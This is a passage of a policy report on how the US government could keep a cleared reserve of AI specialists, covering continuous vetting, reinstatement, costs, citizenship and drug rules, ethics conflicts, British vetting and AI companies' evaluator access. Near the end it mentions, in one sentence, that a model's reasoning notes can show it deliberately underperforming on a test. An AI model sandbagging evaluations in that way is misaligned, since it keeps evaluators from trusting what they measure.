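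Arithmetic gives a similar answer for the high-risk group. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any time in a six-year cycle, the next reinvestigation is on average three years away, so an immediate alert would come three years earlier. The same reasoning gives five years for a ten-year cycle, which is less than the seven-year figure. Late reinvestigations could account for the difference, since agencies often missed their own deadlines.

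Continuous vetting almost certainly finds arrests and debts sooner than a check every six or ten years did. The estimate is weaker evidence about security overall, because it covers only problems that leave a record, and self-reporting would have revealed some of those before the next periodic check anyway. To judge the overall effect, DCSA would also need to compare the problems that the old interviews revealed with those that record checks now miss, but neither it nor the council has published such a comparison. There is also no public count of the alerts that led to a suspended or revoked clearance.

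### The cost of keeping 500 reservists current

Continuous vetting could make a standing reserve of AI experts much cheaper to maintain. Each reservist would need only one full investigation. After that, the routine work would be a form every five years and a response to any alert. At the average rate, 500 reservists would produce about six new alerts a quarter, which one security officer could manage alongside other work.

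By Little's law, if each alert took 13 days to resolve, as at Homeland Security, usually no more than one reservist would have an open alert when a crisis began. If each took six months, about 11 would, or 2 percent of the reserve. Six months is too pessimistic for ordinary alerts but may be realistic for those that need an investigation. Either way, the reserve's managers should resolve alerts as they arise, because a reservist with an open one might be unable to join another agency in the week of the crisis.

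The 1.13 rate may not fit AI specialists, since it covers a broad group of federal workers and contractors. Reservists would also be harder to monitor than ordinary employees. Someone who works at a university or an AI company has no government supervisor to notice a change in behavior, and colleagues there may not know about the clearance. A foreign government's offer of a lucrative research post would not appear in a credit file. A yearly interview with a security officer would fill some of this gap at little cost, and could be combined with the training reservists would need anyway.

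Enrollment in continuous vetting is useful only if the government allows it for people who are waiting for a call and have no current cleared job. Whether the government may do so is a separate legal question.

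## Keeping a clearance without a cleared job

Suppose the laboratory specialist resigns and joins an AI company. An agency would still want him in a crisis, perhaps more than before, since he would know the newest systems. He has already passed a full investigation, but his new job involves no classified information, so he loses his access immediately, and his eligibility may lapse before an agency asks for his help.

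### The last day in a cleared job

Before he leaves, a security officer debriefs him. The officer collects his badge and any classified material, reminds him that he must keep the secrets he knows, and has him sign a form acknowledging this. Federal regulations (eCFR) also require companies that do classified work to tell the government when a cleared employee leaves.

The 1995 executive order requires agencies to end a person's access when the need for it ends. The person can't appeal, because the agency's judgment about need is conclusive, but the decision doesn't count against them. Jones explains in *The 24-Month Clock* that leaving a job is an "administrative termination", so it doesn't trigger the one-year bar that normally follows a denial or revocation.

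He must still protect classified information for as long as it stays classified, under his nondisclosure agreement. To get access, he also had to agree to let investigators see his bank, credit and foreign travel records while he had access and for three years afterward. They can use that consent only in certain circumstances, such as when there is credible evidence of a leak or he has wealth he can't explain.

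Continuous vetting normally stops when someone leaves a cleared job. According to Jones, it covers people only during their period of eligibility, and ClearanceJobs Blog describes returning workers as no longer under it. The government therefore stops checking the person's records just as they start a job that may bring them new foreign colleagues and a lot of money.

### How long eligibility can be revived

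People who work with clearances usually say that one can be revived for two years. The figure has a basis in the 1995 order, as printed in the Federal Register, which requires agencies to reapprove someone who left government employment no more than two years ago if investigators completed the person's last investigation within the previous five years, the person certifies in writing that the information given to them has not changed, and a new record check finds nothing unfavorable. This guarantees returning employees a quick decision, but it does not forbid an agency to take someone back after a longer gap.

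The rule for contractors contains no two-year limit. Jones traces the use of that figure for contractors to a Defense Department manual that a binding regulation replaced in February 2021. Under the regulation, a company can restore access after a break in employment if the person is still eligible and the investigation is still current. If the break has ended the person's eligibility, the government must make a new decision. Two years is still the working assumption, however. In *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work*, Kyzer (2026) wrote in July that eligibility generally stays current for that long.

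The period may soon be longer. According to the government progress report *Personnel Vetting QPR FY24 Q2*, ODNI and OPM issued guidance in January 2024 on "re-establishment of trust", the official term for bringing back a previously trusted person after a break. ClearanceJobs Blog describes a three-year period under the new approach, then a partial check for people who have been away for up to five years. Kyzer says the government is still moving toward the three-year period, so some agencies have probably not adopted it.

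| Situation | What a return requires |
|---|---|
| Still with the same cleared company, but access ended for lack of need | Continued eligibility, a current investigation and no new adverse information |
| Left government less than two years ago, last investigation under five years old | Written certification and a clean record check |
| Left less than three years ago, under the newer approach | New questionnaire, fingerprints and a review by security staff |
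| Left three to five years ago, under the newer approach | New questionnaire and selected checks by DCSA |
| Left more than five years ago | Probably a new investigation |

Congress has also required a study of whether veterans should have five years to return, but Kyzer stresses that this is only an idea. For now, anyone planning emergency staffing should assume a two-year limit.

The age of the specialist's last investigation could be a bigger problem than the length of his absence. It is eight years old, so the order's guarantee does not cover him even if he left last month. He was under continuous vetting for much of that time, but the 1995 order predates continuous vetting and does not specify whether it can substitute for a recent investigation. An agency could still take him back at its discretion.

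Events during his years away could also slow his return. The National Security Law Firm, which represents clearance holders, says a debt, an arrest or a foreign contact during the gap may delay a returning person's access, while someone without such an issue may regain it quickly. If he had been under continuous vetting, the agency would have learned of an arrest or a serious debt when it happened, instead of in the week of the crisis.

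### Eligible but without access

Staying with the same employer is much safer for a clearance than leaving. If a company ends an employee's access only because his project is over, it can usually restore the access later without another investigation. The company must keep reporting adverse information about him for as long as he is eligible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is stricter about the L and Q access it oversees. Its *Reinstatement of access authorization* allows reinstatement only within 24 months, and only if the person has stayed with the same employer and the last investigation is no more than five years old for Q or ten for L.

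The Defense Department has many people in this position. The Performance Accountability Council has charted the department's "eligible, no access" population for each quarter since fiscal year 2014. This group and the group with access have both grown steadily, which the council attributes to more hiring of uniformed personnel and federal law enforcement officers. The chart gives no exact values and leaves out four intelligence agencies. The figures include people who have left but whose eligibility has not yet expired.

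A soldier may need eligibility for his specialty while serving in a post where he reads no classified information, so it would be ordinary for a reservist to hold eligibility without access. The precedent is weaker for an outsider whom the government has never investigated, such as a university researcher. Most people who have eligibility without access presumably got it for a job that required it, while the researcher would be asking for it because of a job she might never do.

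### Whether waiting for a call is a foreseeable need

Her sponsor would have to meet the 1995 order's test of "a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". Because a foreseeable need can lie in the future, the agency does not have to show that she will read a secret report this month. The need must relate to an authorized government function, which for several agencies includes responding to emergencies.

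The "demonstrated" requirement is harder for the agency to meet. A general belief that AI experts might be useful one day would probably not be enough. A written crisis plan would be better evidence, particularly if it specified the role she would fill, the level of information the role requires and the number of people the agency would call.

The next sentence of the order is the hardest for a reserve to satisfy, because it prohibits eligibility "in excess of actual requirements". If the plan requires 40 people who can read Top Secret reports on the first day of a crisis, the agency has an actual requirement for them to be eligible beforehand. This is the better reading, but the order does not mention standby roles, and lawyers at another agency could read it strictly and argue that people who are only waiting do not meet an actual requirement. The same reasoning would not justify making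 4,000 people eligible for a plan that needs 40.

A reservist also has to count as an "employee" under the order's broad definition. A signed agreement and some regular duties would make this easier to show. Attending a classified exercise each year would give her a current need for access as well as a future one.

The foreseeable-need rule has one exception, for agencies that make eligibility a condition of employment for everyone, as the main intelligence agencies do. Such an agency could use the exception by employing reservists part-time, but the order's limit on numbers would still apply.

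Companies have less freedom because the ban on a "cache" of cleared staff applies to them, and they can sponsor recruits early only if the job starts within 45 days of the government granting eligibility (DCSA's FAQs give 30 days, but the regulation allows 45). A company therefore can't assemble a reserve on its own initiative, but it might be able to if an agency paid for one. LawAI proposes "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on retainer for rapid activation. If such a contract required the company to supply cleared specialists within 48 hours, their eligibility would arguably be a contractual requirement. Writing classified exercises into the contract would strengthen that argument.

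### Arrangements that already keep people eligible

The government already maintains clearances for several kinds of people whose main job is elsewhere or who work for it only occasionally.

| Arrangement | Sponsor | Who pays for vetting | Who receives reports of foreign travel and contacts | Security training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling military reservist | Military service | The service | Unit security manager | Initial briefing and regular refreshers |
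| Individual Ready Reserve | Military service, usually with no current need | The service, if it recalls the person | No unit security manager | Usually none until recall |
| Intelligence reserve or retiree program | Intelligence agency | The agency | The agency's security office | Set by the agency |
| Consultant to a cleared company | The company | Usually the government | Company security officer, who informs the government | Initial briefing, refreshers and debriefing |
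| Special government employee | Employing agency | The agency | The agency's security office | Agency briefing and refreshers |
| Advisory board member | Agency the board advises | The agency | The agency's security office | Agency briefing and refreshers |

Drilling reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Many need clearances for their military jobs, and those who hold them still have reporting duties between drills. An engineer in the reserves who flies abroad for her civilian employer may have to tell her unit first. Reservists like her are the closest model for an AI reservist, because the military vets them partly for a mobilization that may never come, though they may also use their clearances at drills.

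Members of the Individual Ready Reserve have left active or drilling service but still owe time under their original commitment, usually eight years in total. They do not drill or draw regular pay, but the military can recall them. Their clearance eligibility may remain on record for a while, but no unit has an immediate reason to renew it. They therefore cost little to keep on a list but may not be ready when called.

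Intelligence agencies can bring back retirees. The 2004 intelligence reform act also allows the Director of National Intelligence to establish a National Intelligence Reserve Corps of former intelligence employees who volunteer for temporary work in emergencies. The director decides what counts as an emergency and may pay members' travel costs for training. The law is a precedent for an emergency reserve for secret work, but it excludes nearly all the AI specialists a government would want because it covers only former intelligence employees.

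A consultant to a cleared company counts as its employee for security purposes. Consultants may see classified information only on the company's premises or during authorized visits, so a professor who consults for the company could not work on classified material from a university office. The contractor rule does not cover consultants who work directly for an agency, which clears them under its own procedures.

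A special government employee is someone an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days in a year. This status mainly determines which ethics rules apply and does not itself confer eligibility for access to classified information. LawAI suggests using it for AI reservists. Advisory board members often have it too. The Defense Science Board, for example, draws members from universities and industry and often relies on classified briefings when advising the Defense Department.

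Another precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government since about 1960. Many members hold high-level clearances while teaching at universities, and they do much of their work in a summer study. Neither group is strictly on standby, because its members regularly work on classified questions. But the two groups show that a few weeks of such work a year can be enough to keep an outside scientist cleared.

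The government-wide directive on reporting foreign travel and contacts covers people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. A reservist with eligibility but no access might fall outside it unless the agency designated the reserve post as sensitive. Some duties in the 1995 order apply to anyone with eligibility, including the duty to report anyone who tries to obtain classified information without authorization. The order also requires agencies to run continuing security education. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) has separate appendices on security awareness and on reporting.

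### What 500 people would cost for five years

Under the rates in DCSA (2025), which took effect on October 1, 2026, a standard Top Secret investigation costs a civilian agency $5,890. The Defense Department pays $6,240, which includes adjudication. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 or $94.80 per person per year.

| Cost at October 2026 prices | Civilian agency | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Top Secret investigations | $2,945,000 | $3,120,000 |
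| Continuous vetting for 500 people, five years | $208,500 | $237,000 |
| Total | $3,153,500 | $3,357,000 |
| Per person per year | $1,261 | $1,343 |

The civilian total leaves out adjudication, which the agency would do itself or buy separately. Priority handling adds about 8 percent to the price of an investigation. DCSA also charges $990 when a case requires coverage abroad, as many AI researchers' cases might. If the Defense Department paid for priority handling and coverage abroad in all 500 cases, the total would be about $4.1 million.

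People would also leave the reserve. If 50 left each year and the department replaced them with people who needed new investigations, four rounds of replacements would add about $1.25 million to the basic total. Recruiting former clearance holders whose eligibility could still be revived would cost less.

Almost all of this money pays for the first investigation, which costs the Defense Department as much as about 66 years of continuous vetting. It would therefore make little financial sense to let a trained reservist's eligibility lapse and then start again.

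Investigation prices are hard to predict over five years. According to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*, the price of a standard Top Secret investigation rose by about a third, from $4,435 in fiscal year 2024 to $5,890 in 2026. DCSA had expected to raise its prices by another 10 percent for 2027 but kept them unchanged, crediting savings from its review of delays.

Training could cost more than the basic vetting. Two days of training a year for each reservist, at an assumed $2,000 for pay and travel, would cost $5 million over five years. Security officers' time and any polygraphs would be extra.

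DCSA bills the agency that requests the vetting and, with some exceptions, will not accept continuous vetting requests until the agency has signed an agreement committing the funds. It can also suspend the service if the agency does not pay on time. An office created during a crisis might have to complete this paperwork before DCSA could investigate anyone.

Continuous vetting costs less than $100 a year, and some former clearance holders would gladly pay for it themselves. Kyzer argues that they should be better able to maintain their eligibility while working outside cleared jobs, but Jones notes that private citizens currently have no form they can file to do this. Sponsors receive the alerts, decide what they mean and judge whether the person still needs to be eligible, and it is unclear who would do this for people who paid for their own vetting.

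### More people to watch, more duties for private citizens

Security officials have good reason to dislike large reserves. Every extra eligible person is someone a foreign intelligence service might recruit, and a list of AI experts whom the government plans to call in an emergency would be valuable to that service. An adversary could approach a reservist years before an emergency and wait for her to be called up.

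Monitoring 500 more people would add little work when the cleared population is already in the millions, and those people would have few secrets to betray while their access was switched off. Someone who left a cleared job 23 months ago may return after a certification and a record check, although no one has monitored him since. The government would know more about a reservist under continuous vetting. The objection becomes much stronger if agencies start adding people for prestige, or if companies use the reserve to get their staff cleared for free. The sponsoring agency would have to review the list regularly and remove people whose roles had disappeared.

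The burden on reservists is a stronger objection. They would have to disclose their finances, relatives and past drug use to the government, update the questionnaire every five years, and perhaps report private trips abroad, all for a job they might never be asked to do. For foreign contacts, the government-wide directive mainly requires reports of close, continuing relationships and of contacts with suspected intelligence officers, not of every conversation. That could still be awkward for a researcher whose closest collaborators live in other countries.

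Membership would be voluntary, and people could leave. The contractor rule already covers employees who no longer want access, though the company must report the reason. Those who leave must still protect the secrets they have learned, which is a reason to tell reservists as little as possible before they are called. But the legal case for a reserve is stronger if its members handle classified material every year. A short annual exercise using a few Secret documents might satisfy the lawyers while giving reservists few secrets to protect.

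## Who cannot be cleared and who will not apply

A reserve would spare experts the wait for vetting, but only those whom the government can clear and who agree to be vetted. Suppose the university researcher recommends a colleague who designed some of the best tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. He is an Indian citizen who has lived in the United States for nine years, so he could not get a clearance even if DCSA doubled its staff. Other colleagues may be eligible but refuse to apply because of the questions they would have to answer or the restrictions they would face afterward.

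### Limited access for non-citizens

The 1995 executive order reserves eligibility for US citizens, so even a permanent resident can't hold a clearance. A non-citizen can usually get, at most, a limited access authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it allows access no higher than Secret, covers one program or project, and ends when that work does. It is not a finding of eligibility, so the holder could not take it to another agency.

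A Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) limits these authorizations to rare cases in which a specific project urgently needs a person's unusual skill and no US citizen who holds a clearance or could get one is available. The checklist also rules out interim access while a request is pending. Under a version on STIG Viewer (2026), inspectors check that a cleared US citizen keeps the classified material under continuous control.

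The 1995 order also bars officials from giving a non-citizen access above the level that the government could release to that person's country, and it requires that investigators be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life. A British engineer might meet both conditions. A Chinese engineer would almost certainly fail the first, however long she had lived in the United States. An Indian engineer's chances would be somewhere in between, since the United States shares some classified military information with India.

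In a real crisis, a non-citizen who wrote the tests might meet the hardest requirement on the checklist, because perhaps no citizen could replace him. He still could not read Top Secret reports on who is downloading the stolen model. But the emergency disclosure rule does not exclude non-citizens, so an agency head could arguably show him one report if lives were in immediate danger.

He could do unclassified work in the meantime, although the government can restrict that too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a June 12, 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department required a license before anyone could release two Anthropic models to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but a similar order during a crisis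 could exclude the colleague when the agency needed him.

Some members of Congress want permanent restrictions. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that in January 2026 eleven senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from the National Laboratories. About 3,200 had permission to enter and work there in fiscal year 2024. The article calls this permission "clearance", but it does not include access to secrets.

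### How many AI researchers are not citizens

Most published figures record where researchers were born or studied, not their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities over the last decade. The Association of American Universities cites a National Science Board figure that 57 percent of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born.

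These figures overstate the share of people the citizenship rule excludes, because many immigrants become citizens and can then hold clearances. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* puts holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, at 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. That understates the excluded share, because it leaves out permanent residents and people on student visas. It also counts only the capped part of the H-1B program, and universities can hire outside the cap.

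According to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), 59 percent of Indian-born and 48 percent of Chinese-born workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were not US citizens in 2023. Among doctoral computer and mathematical scientists, 57 percent are foreign-born. If 48 to 59 percent of that group were also not citizens, non-citizens would make up roughly 27 to 34 percent of all doctoral computer and mathematical scientists.

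So the rule probably excludes about three in ten of the most qualified people. The share could be higher in AI, where researchers tend to be young and have had less time to naturalize. It could be lower because the Board's data include nurses and technicians, whose immigration histories may differ.

Losing three in ten experts matters because a crisis may require the people who built or tested a particular system. If experts were interchangeable, a reserve of 500 could recruit entirely from the other seven in ten. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants and seven born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Some may be US citizens, and the government would need to know which ones if someone stole a model from that lab.

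### Family and contacts abroad

Naturalized citizens can hold clearances on the same terms as other citizens, and a second citizenship does not disqualify them by itself. Relatives abroad more often cause difficulty. Under the guideline on foreign influence, an adjudicator asks whether a relationship creates a heightened risk that a foreign government could pressure or manipulate the applicant. The answer depends on the country, the relative's job, the closeness of the relationship and the strength of the applicant's ties to the United States.

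If the researcher's brother teaches music in Canada, the adjudicator may need little more than an explanation from her. If he works for a state laboratory in China, she would have to show that she is unlikely ever to face a choice between his safety and her duty to protect secrets. The Defense Department's appeal board, which hears contractors' cases, has said that applicants with close relatives in a hostile country carry a very heavy burden of persuasion. Some still succeed, particularly those who have lived in the United States for decades.

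Professional contacts usually count for less than family, but AI researchers have many of them. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that under the Pentagon's rules for research grants, co-authorship with a scientist in China is not enough to deny an American researcher funding. Officials must look at the researcher's affiliations and sources of money. Clearance adjudicators likewise look beyond the fact of contact, but LawAI's interviewees said agencies reach different results from the same guidelines.

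Early vetting would help those in this group who apply, since most of the difficulty is the time it takes to investigate relationships overseas. Some may not apply. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42 percent felt the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutors had charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists under a Justice Department program called the China Initiative, then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times. Someone who watched a colleague go through that might not want to give the government a list of relatives. The survey did not cover clearances, so it is not evidence of how many would refuse.

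### Drug use

Federal law bars agencies from granting a clearance to anyone who is addicted to drugs or currently uses them unlawfully, and agencies can't waive this ban. They have discretion over past use. The adjudicative guidelines set no waiting period and let applicants reduce the concern by showing that they have stopped, for example by signing a statement that they will abstain and that any further use is grounds for revocation.

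LawAI found that, in practice, agencies often treat drug use within 365 days of an application as disqualifying. Some have almost no tolerance for earlier use either, while others may overlook use from several years ago. Marijuana counts even where state law permits it, because federal law still restricts it. In 2021, the director of national intelligence advised agencies that earlier recreational marijuana use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself.

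In its November 2025 report on surge capacity, LawAI suggested that agencies shorten the period for highly qualified AI specialists, or that agency heads grant waivers regularly rather than occasionally, as they do now. An applicant would qualify if a written justification showed that a specific, urgent mission needed their skills and an assessment found that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. Extreme cases would not qualify.

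The case for this change is that many of these people already protect valuable secrets at their companies, and someone who used marijuana six months ago is not obviously more likely to betray a country than someone who used it thirteen months ago. One objection is fairness, since a soldier could lose a clearance for conduct that an agency excused in a well-paid engineer. The benefit is also hard to estimate. LawAI's interviewees thought the rules discouraged people, especially around Silicon Valley, but LawAI doesn't estimate how many.

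A reserve would make the dispute less important because recruiters could tell candidates to stop using drugs and apply a year later. An agency that first calls candidates in the week of a crisis can't wait that long. Candidates would still have to disclose past use, and lying about it is a crime that usually hurts an application more than the drug use itself.

### Company stock and later work

The laboratory specialist who joined an AI company has a financial conflict of interest. Much of his pay is stock that he will receive over several years. If an agency asked him to judge how dangerous a rival's stolen model was, his answer might lead the government to restrict that rival, which could raise the value of his own shares.

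Federal criminal law bars government employees from working personally and substantially on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. According to LawAI, the Office of Government Ethics warns that a potential conflict arises as soon as someone receives stock, even if they can't yet sell it.

His agency could make him a special government employee, a status for short-term staff that would let him keep his company salary, which ordinary federal employees can't do. But the criminal ban would still apply. He could sell his shares if the company allowed it, but few people would do that for two weeks of service. Regular federal employees who sell assets to resolve a conflict of interest can often defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees can't.

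The agency could instead waive the conflict or keep him away from decisions that affect his company or its rivals. Its ethics lawyers could start reviewing his holdings when he joined the reserve, but they could not finish then, because nobody knows in advance which company a crisis will involve. LawAI expects waivers to require case-by-case decisions. In a field with few leading companies, keeping him away from decisions about all of them might leave him little to do.

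A contract may work better for company staff, because the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally do not apply to contractors. The agency would still have to prevent the contractor from gaining an unfair advantage in later bids, and only government officials could make the final decisions.

Restrictions after service can last much longer than the service. A former federal employee who worked substantially on a particular matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, may never represent anyone before the government on that matter. He can still return to his company and advise colleagues on it privately. However, LawAI notes that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the rule more broadly and tell staff that if they worked substantially on a matter in government, they cannot work on it at the university. LawAI thinks this may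 be excessive caution.

### Duties that follow a clearance

Federal employees must generally submit an itinerary and get approval before private foreign travel, while contractors' employees only have to report the trip. A researcher who spends a month each summer at a foreign university would have to tell a security officer each time. These rules are tedious for someone who travels to several conferences a year, but they rarely prevent a trip.

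Review of publications could be a greater deterrent. The standard nondisclosure agreement for classified information does not require people to submit everything they write, but the separate agreement for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires them to submit anything that contains or might be based on SCI before showing it to anyone not authorized to see it. The government may take up to 30 working days to respond, and the duty to submit lasts for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book without review, and let the government take his earnings from it.

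A researcher who had spent a week reading SCI reports on stolen model weights might have to send a later paper on detecting such thefts to the government for review, and miss a conference deadline as a result. A paper on faster training methods would probably not need review. An agency could spare most reservists the review requirement by limiting them to Secret material and keeping SCI for the few who need it.

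There is little direct evidence that researchers refuse clearances because of these duties, and LawAI leaves it to future research whether agencies should revise the duties. In its interviews, though, several researchers at leading AI companies said that they, and probably their peers, would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security because of its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

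General hostility to government work is probably not the main problem. In a 2020 survey of American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most were positive or neutral about projects funded by the Defense Department, and more were willing when the purpose was humanitarian. People may respond differently to a form that asks about their relatives and drug use than to a survey question. Still, a reserve meant to stop a pathogen or a runaway model would probably recruit more easily than one with a vague national security purpose.

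### How the United Kingdom vets people

British vetting depends more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship. Departments reserve some sensitive posts for British nationals, but foreign residents can hold several levels of clearance.

| Level | What it mainly allows | UK residence normally expected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Ordinary government work | No fixed period |
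| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work close to people or sites that terrorists might target | 3 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret information and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret information | 10 years |

The baseline standard is a check of identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record, and is not a formal clearance. The residence periods are a guide, because investigators mainly need enough of a record to check. If the Indian colleague had spent his nine years in London instead, a British department could probably have obtained a Security Check for him and given him regular access to Secret reports.

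UK Security Vetting, the government's main vetting service, has also had backlogs. In January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the service had been missing its targets and that the delays were making departments' work harder. The targets were 25 days for a Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, the highest level. Even if the service met them, Developed Vetting would take more than three months, so Britain could not vet a newcomer for Top Secret work during a short crisis either.

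The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, requires less of most recruits. In its job advertisements, it has asked recruits to pass a criminal record check and meet the baseline standard before they start, and has strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check. It mentions higher clearance only for particular posts. The institute can therefore employ foreign specialists on unclassified testing and reserve the slower checks for staff who handle secrets. An American reserve could do the same, at least for work on public models or on systems that a company agreed to open.

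### Whether allies accept each other's clearances

A British clearance does not carry over to a job at an American agency. A British engineer with Developed Vetting who took such a job would be a non-citizen under the 1995 order and could normally get limited access at most.

She would be in a much better position as a representative of her own government. Britain and the United States have long-standing agreements to protect each other's secrets, under which Britain can confirm her clearance to the American agency receiving her. American officials may then show her information that the United States has approved for release to Britain, including some Top Secret intelligence. Similar agreements cover other close allies, and NATO members vet their own nationals for access to the alliance's classified information.

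Borrowing an ally's staff is one of the fastest ways to add cleared experts. Britain's AI Security Institute could lend Washington specialists who already have the right clearance, and they might start within days if the two governments had agreed the terms beforehand. They would have to remain British officials, and they could not see reports that American agencies had marked as closed to foreigners. If intelligence on stolen model weights carried that marking, for example, American officials would need the agency that wrote it to approve a version they could share.

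## How AI companies vet people and guard confidential information

If thieves copied an AI company's model, a British specialist could arrive in Washington fully cleared and still have no right to open the company's log files. No government standard covers how AI companies vet people, and the companies publish no figures on how long their checks take. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' descriptions of their own security, the terms they offer outside evaluators, and news reports.

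### Checks and compartments inside the company

A technology company usually makes a job offer and then pays a screening firm to check the candidate. The firm confirms the candidate's identity, education and past jobs, and searches court records. It can often finish within days, because it doesn't interview neighbors or weigh foreign ties. The leading AI companies don't publish their criteria or say how many people fail. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the companies tightening their screening because they feared Chinese espionage, so their checks may now go further than the usual ones.

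The companies have published more about what employees can access once they start work. They generally use role-based access, in which a person's job determines which files and systems they can open, much as need-to-know rules limit people with clearances. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced stricter protection for a model that it thought might help someone build biological weapons. It described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. A thief with one employee's password would need a second account, and the weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take long enough for someone to notice.

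Companies also divide sensitive projects into compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The arrangement resembles SCI, except that the company writes the rules and can change them quickly.

Insider-risk teams watch for employees who download unusual amounts of data or ask for access they don't need. OpenAI has advertised for investigators to do this work. A company can learn a lot about what people do on its network but little about their debts and arrests, which continuous vetting covers for clearance holders. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it was meant to withstand. A company that doubts it could stop a determined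 employee has good reason to hesitate before letting in outsiders during a crisis.

### What the law lets a company ask

A private company can't search the FBI's counterintelligence files or the government's clearance databases. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited a candidate, the company will probably find out only if the FBI decides to warn it.

Employment law also rules out many of the questions on Standard Form 86. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a candidate's written permission to order a report from a screening firm, and must show her the report before rejecting her because of it. In California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, an employer generally can't ask about criminal history until it has made a conditional offer, and can't ask about past cannabis use unless the job requires a federal clearance or background check. Another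 federal law stops most private employers from requiring a polygraph.

Relatives abroad are the hardest subject for companies to handle in vetting. A clearance adjudicator may take into account that an applicant's brother works at a Chinese state laboratory, but a company that rejected the applicant for that reason could face a claim of national-origin discrimination. Federal law also generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. These rules give employees more protection than independent experts, whom a company can usually turn away without giving a reason.

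### Government help under NSPM-11

In June 2026, Section 4(c) of President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing systems together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the program as voluntary for companies.

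The memorandum, which also ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts, does not define this assistance or create new legal powers. The Privacy Act limits what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their consent. Agencies could probably train a company's security staff, explain how foreign intelligence services approach engineers, or check a candidate's name with the candidate's consent. Congress has required more in other industries. Nuclear power plant operators, for example, must submit fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check on anyone with unescorted access. No comparable law covers AI developers.

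Agencies would also have to decide what happens when a check turns up something bad. Someone denied a clearance normally receives written reasons and can appeal. But if a company drops a job candidate after a quiet warning from an agency, she might never learn why, and the memorandum sets out no procedure for her to contest the warning.

A few people may already have passed both kinds of vetting. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the National Security Agency has an arrangement with Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models. The article gives no numbers or dates, so it is weak evidence of how many such people exist. Still, they would be among the first people worth calling in a crisis like the theft of the weights.

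### How an outside expert gets in

The university researcher from the opening example would first sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the agreements that outside evaluators sign. The agreements' definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, everything those models produce, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator may publish noncommercial research if it reveals none of this and OpenAI has approved it in writing. One extract ends the duty of secrecy two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

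OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline it. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators would suit a planned study better than an emergency. A researcher who found that an unreleased model gave dangerous help with a pathogen could not publish that finding without the company's permission.

Her contract would also determine how much she could see. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, with its safeguards in place. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some outside groups a special interface to early versions. Testers in biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read its reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Those notes can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. In other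 projects, evaluators reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead of running their own tests, which would have needed computing equipment that few outsiders have.

Evaluators get the most access when they work on the company's premises. An evaluator there may get a desk and a company laptop, see training records and source code, and talk to staff, and the company can control the computers she uses. The researcher would need this kind of access to examine the logs from the theft.

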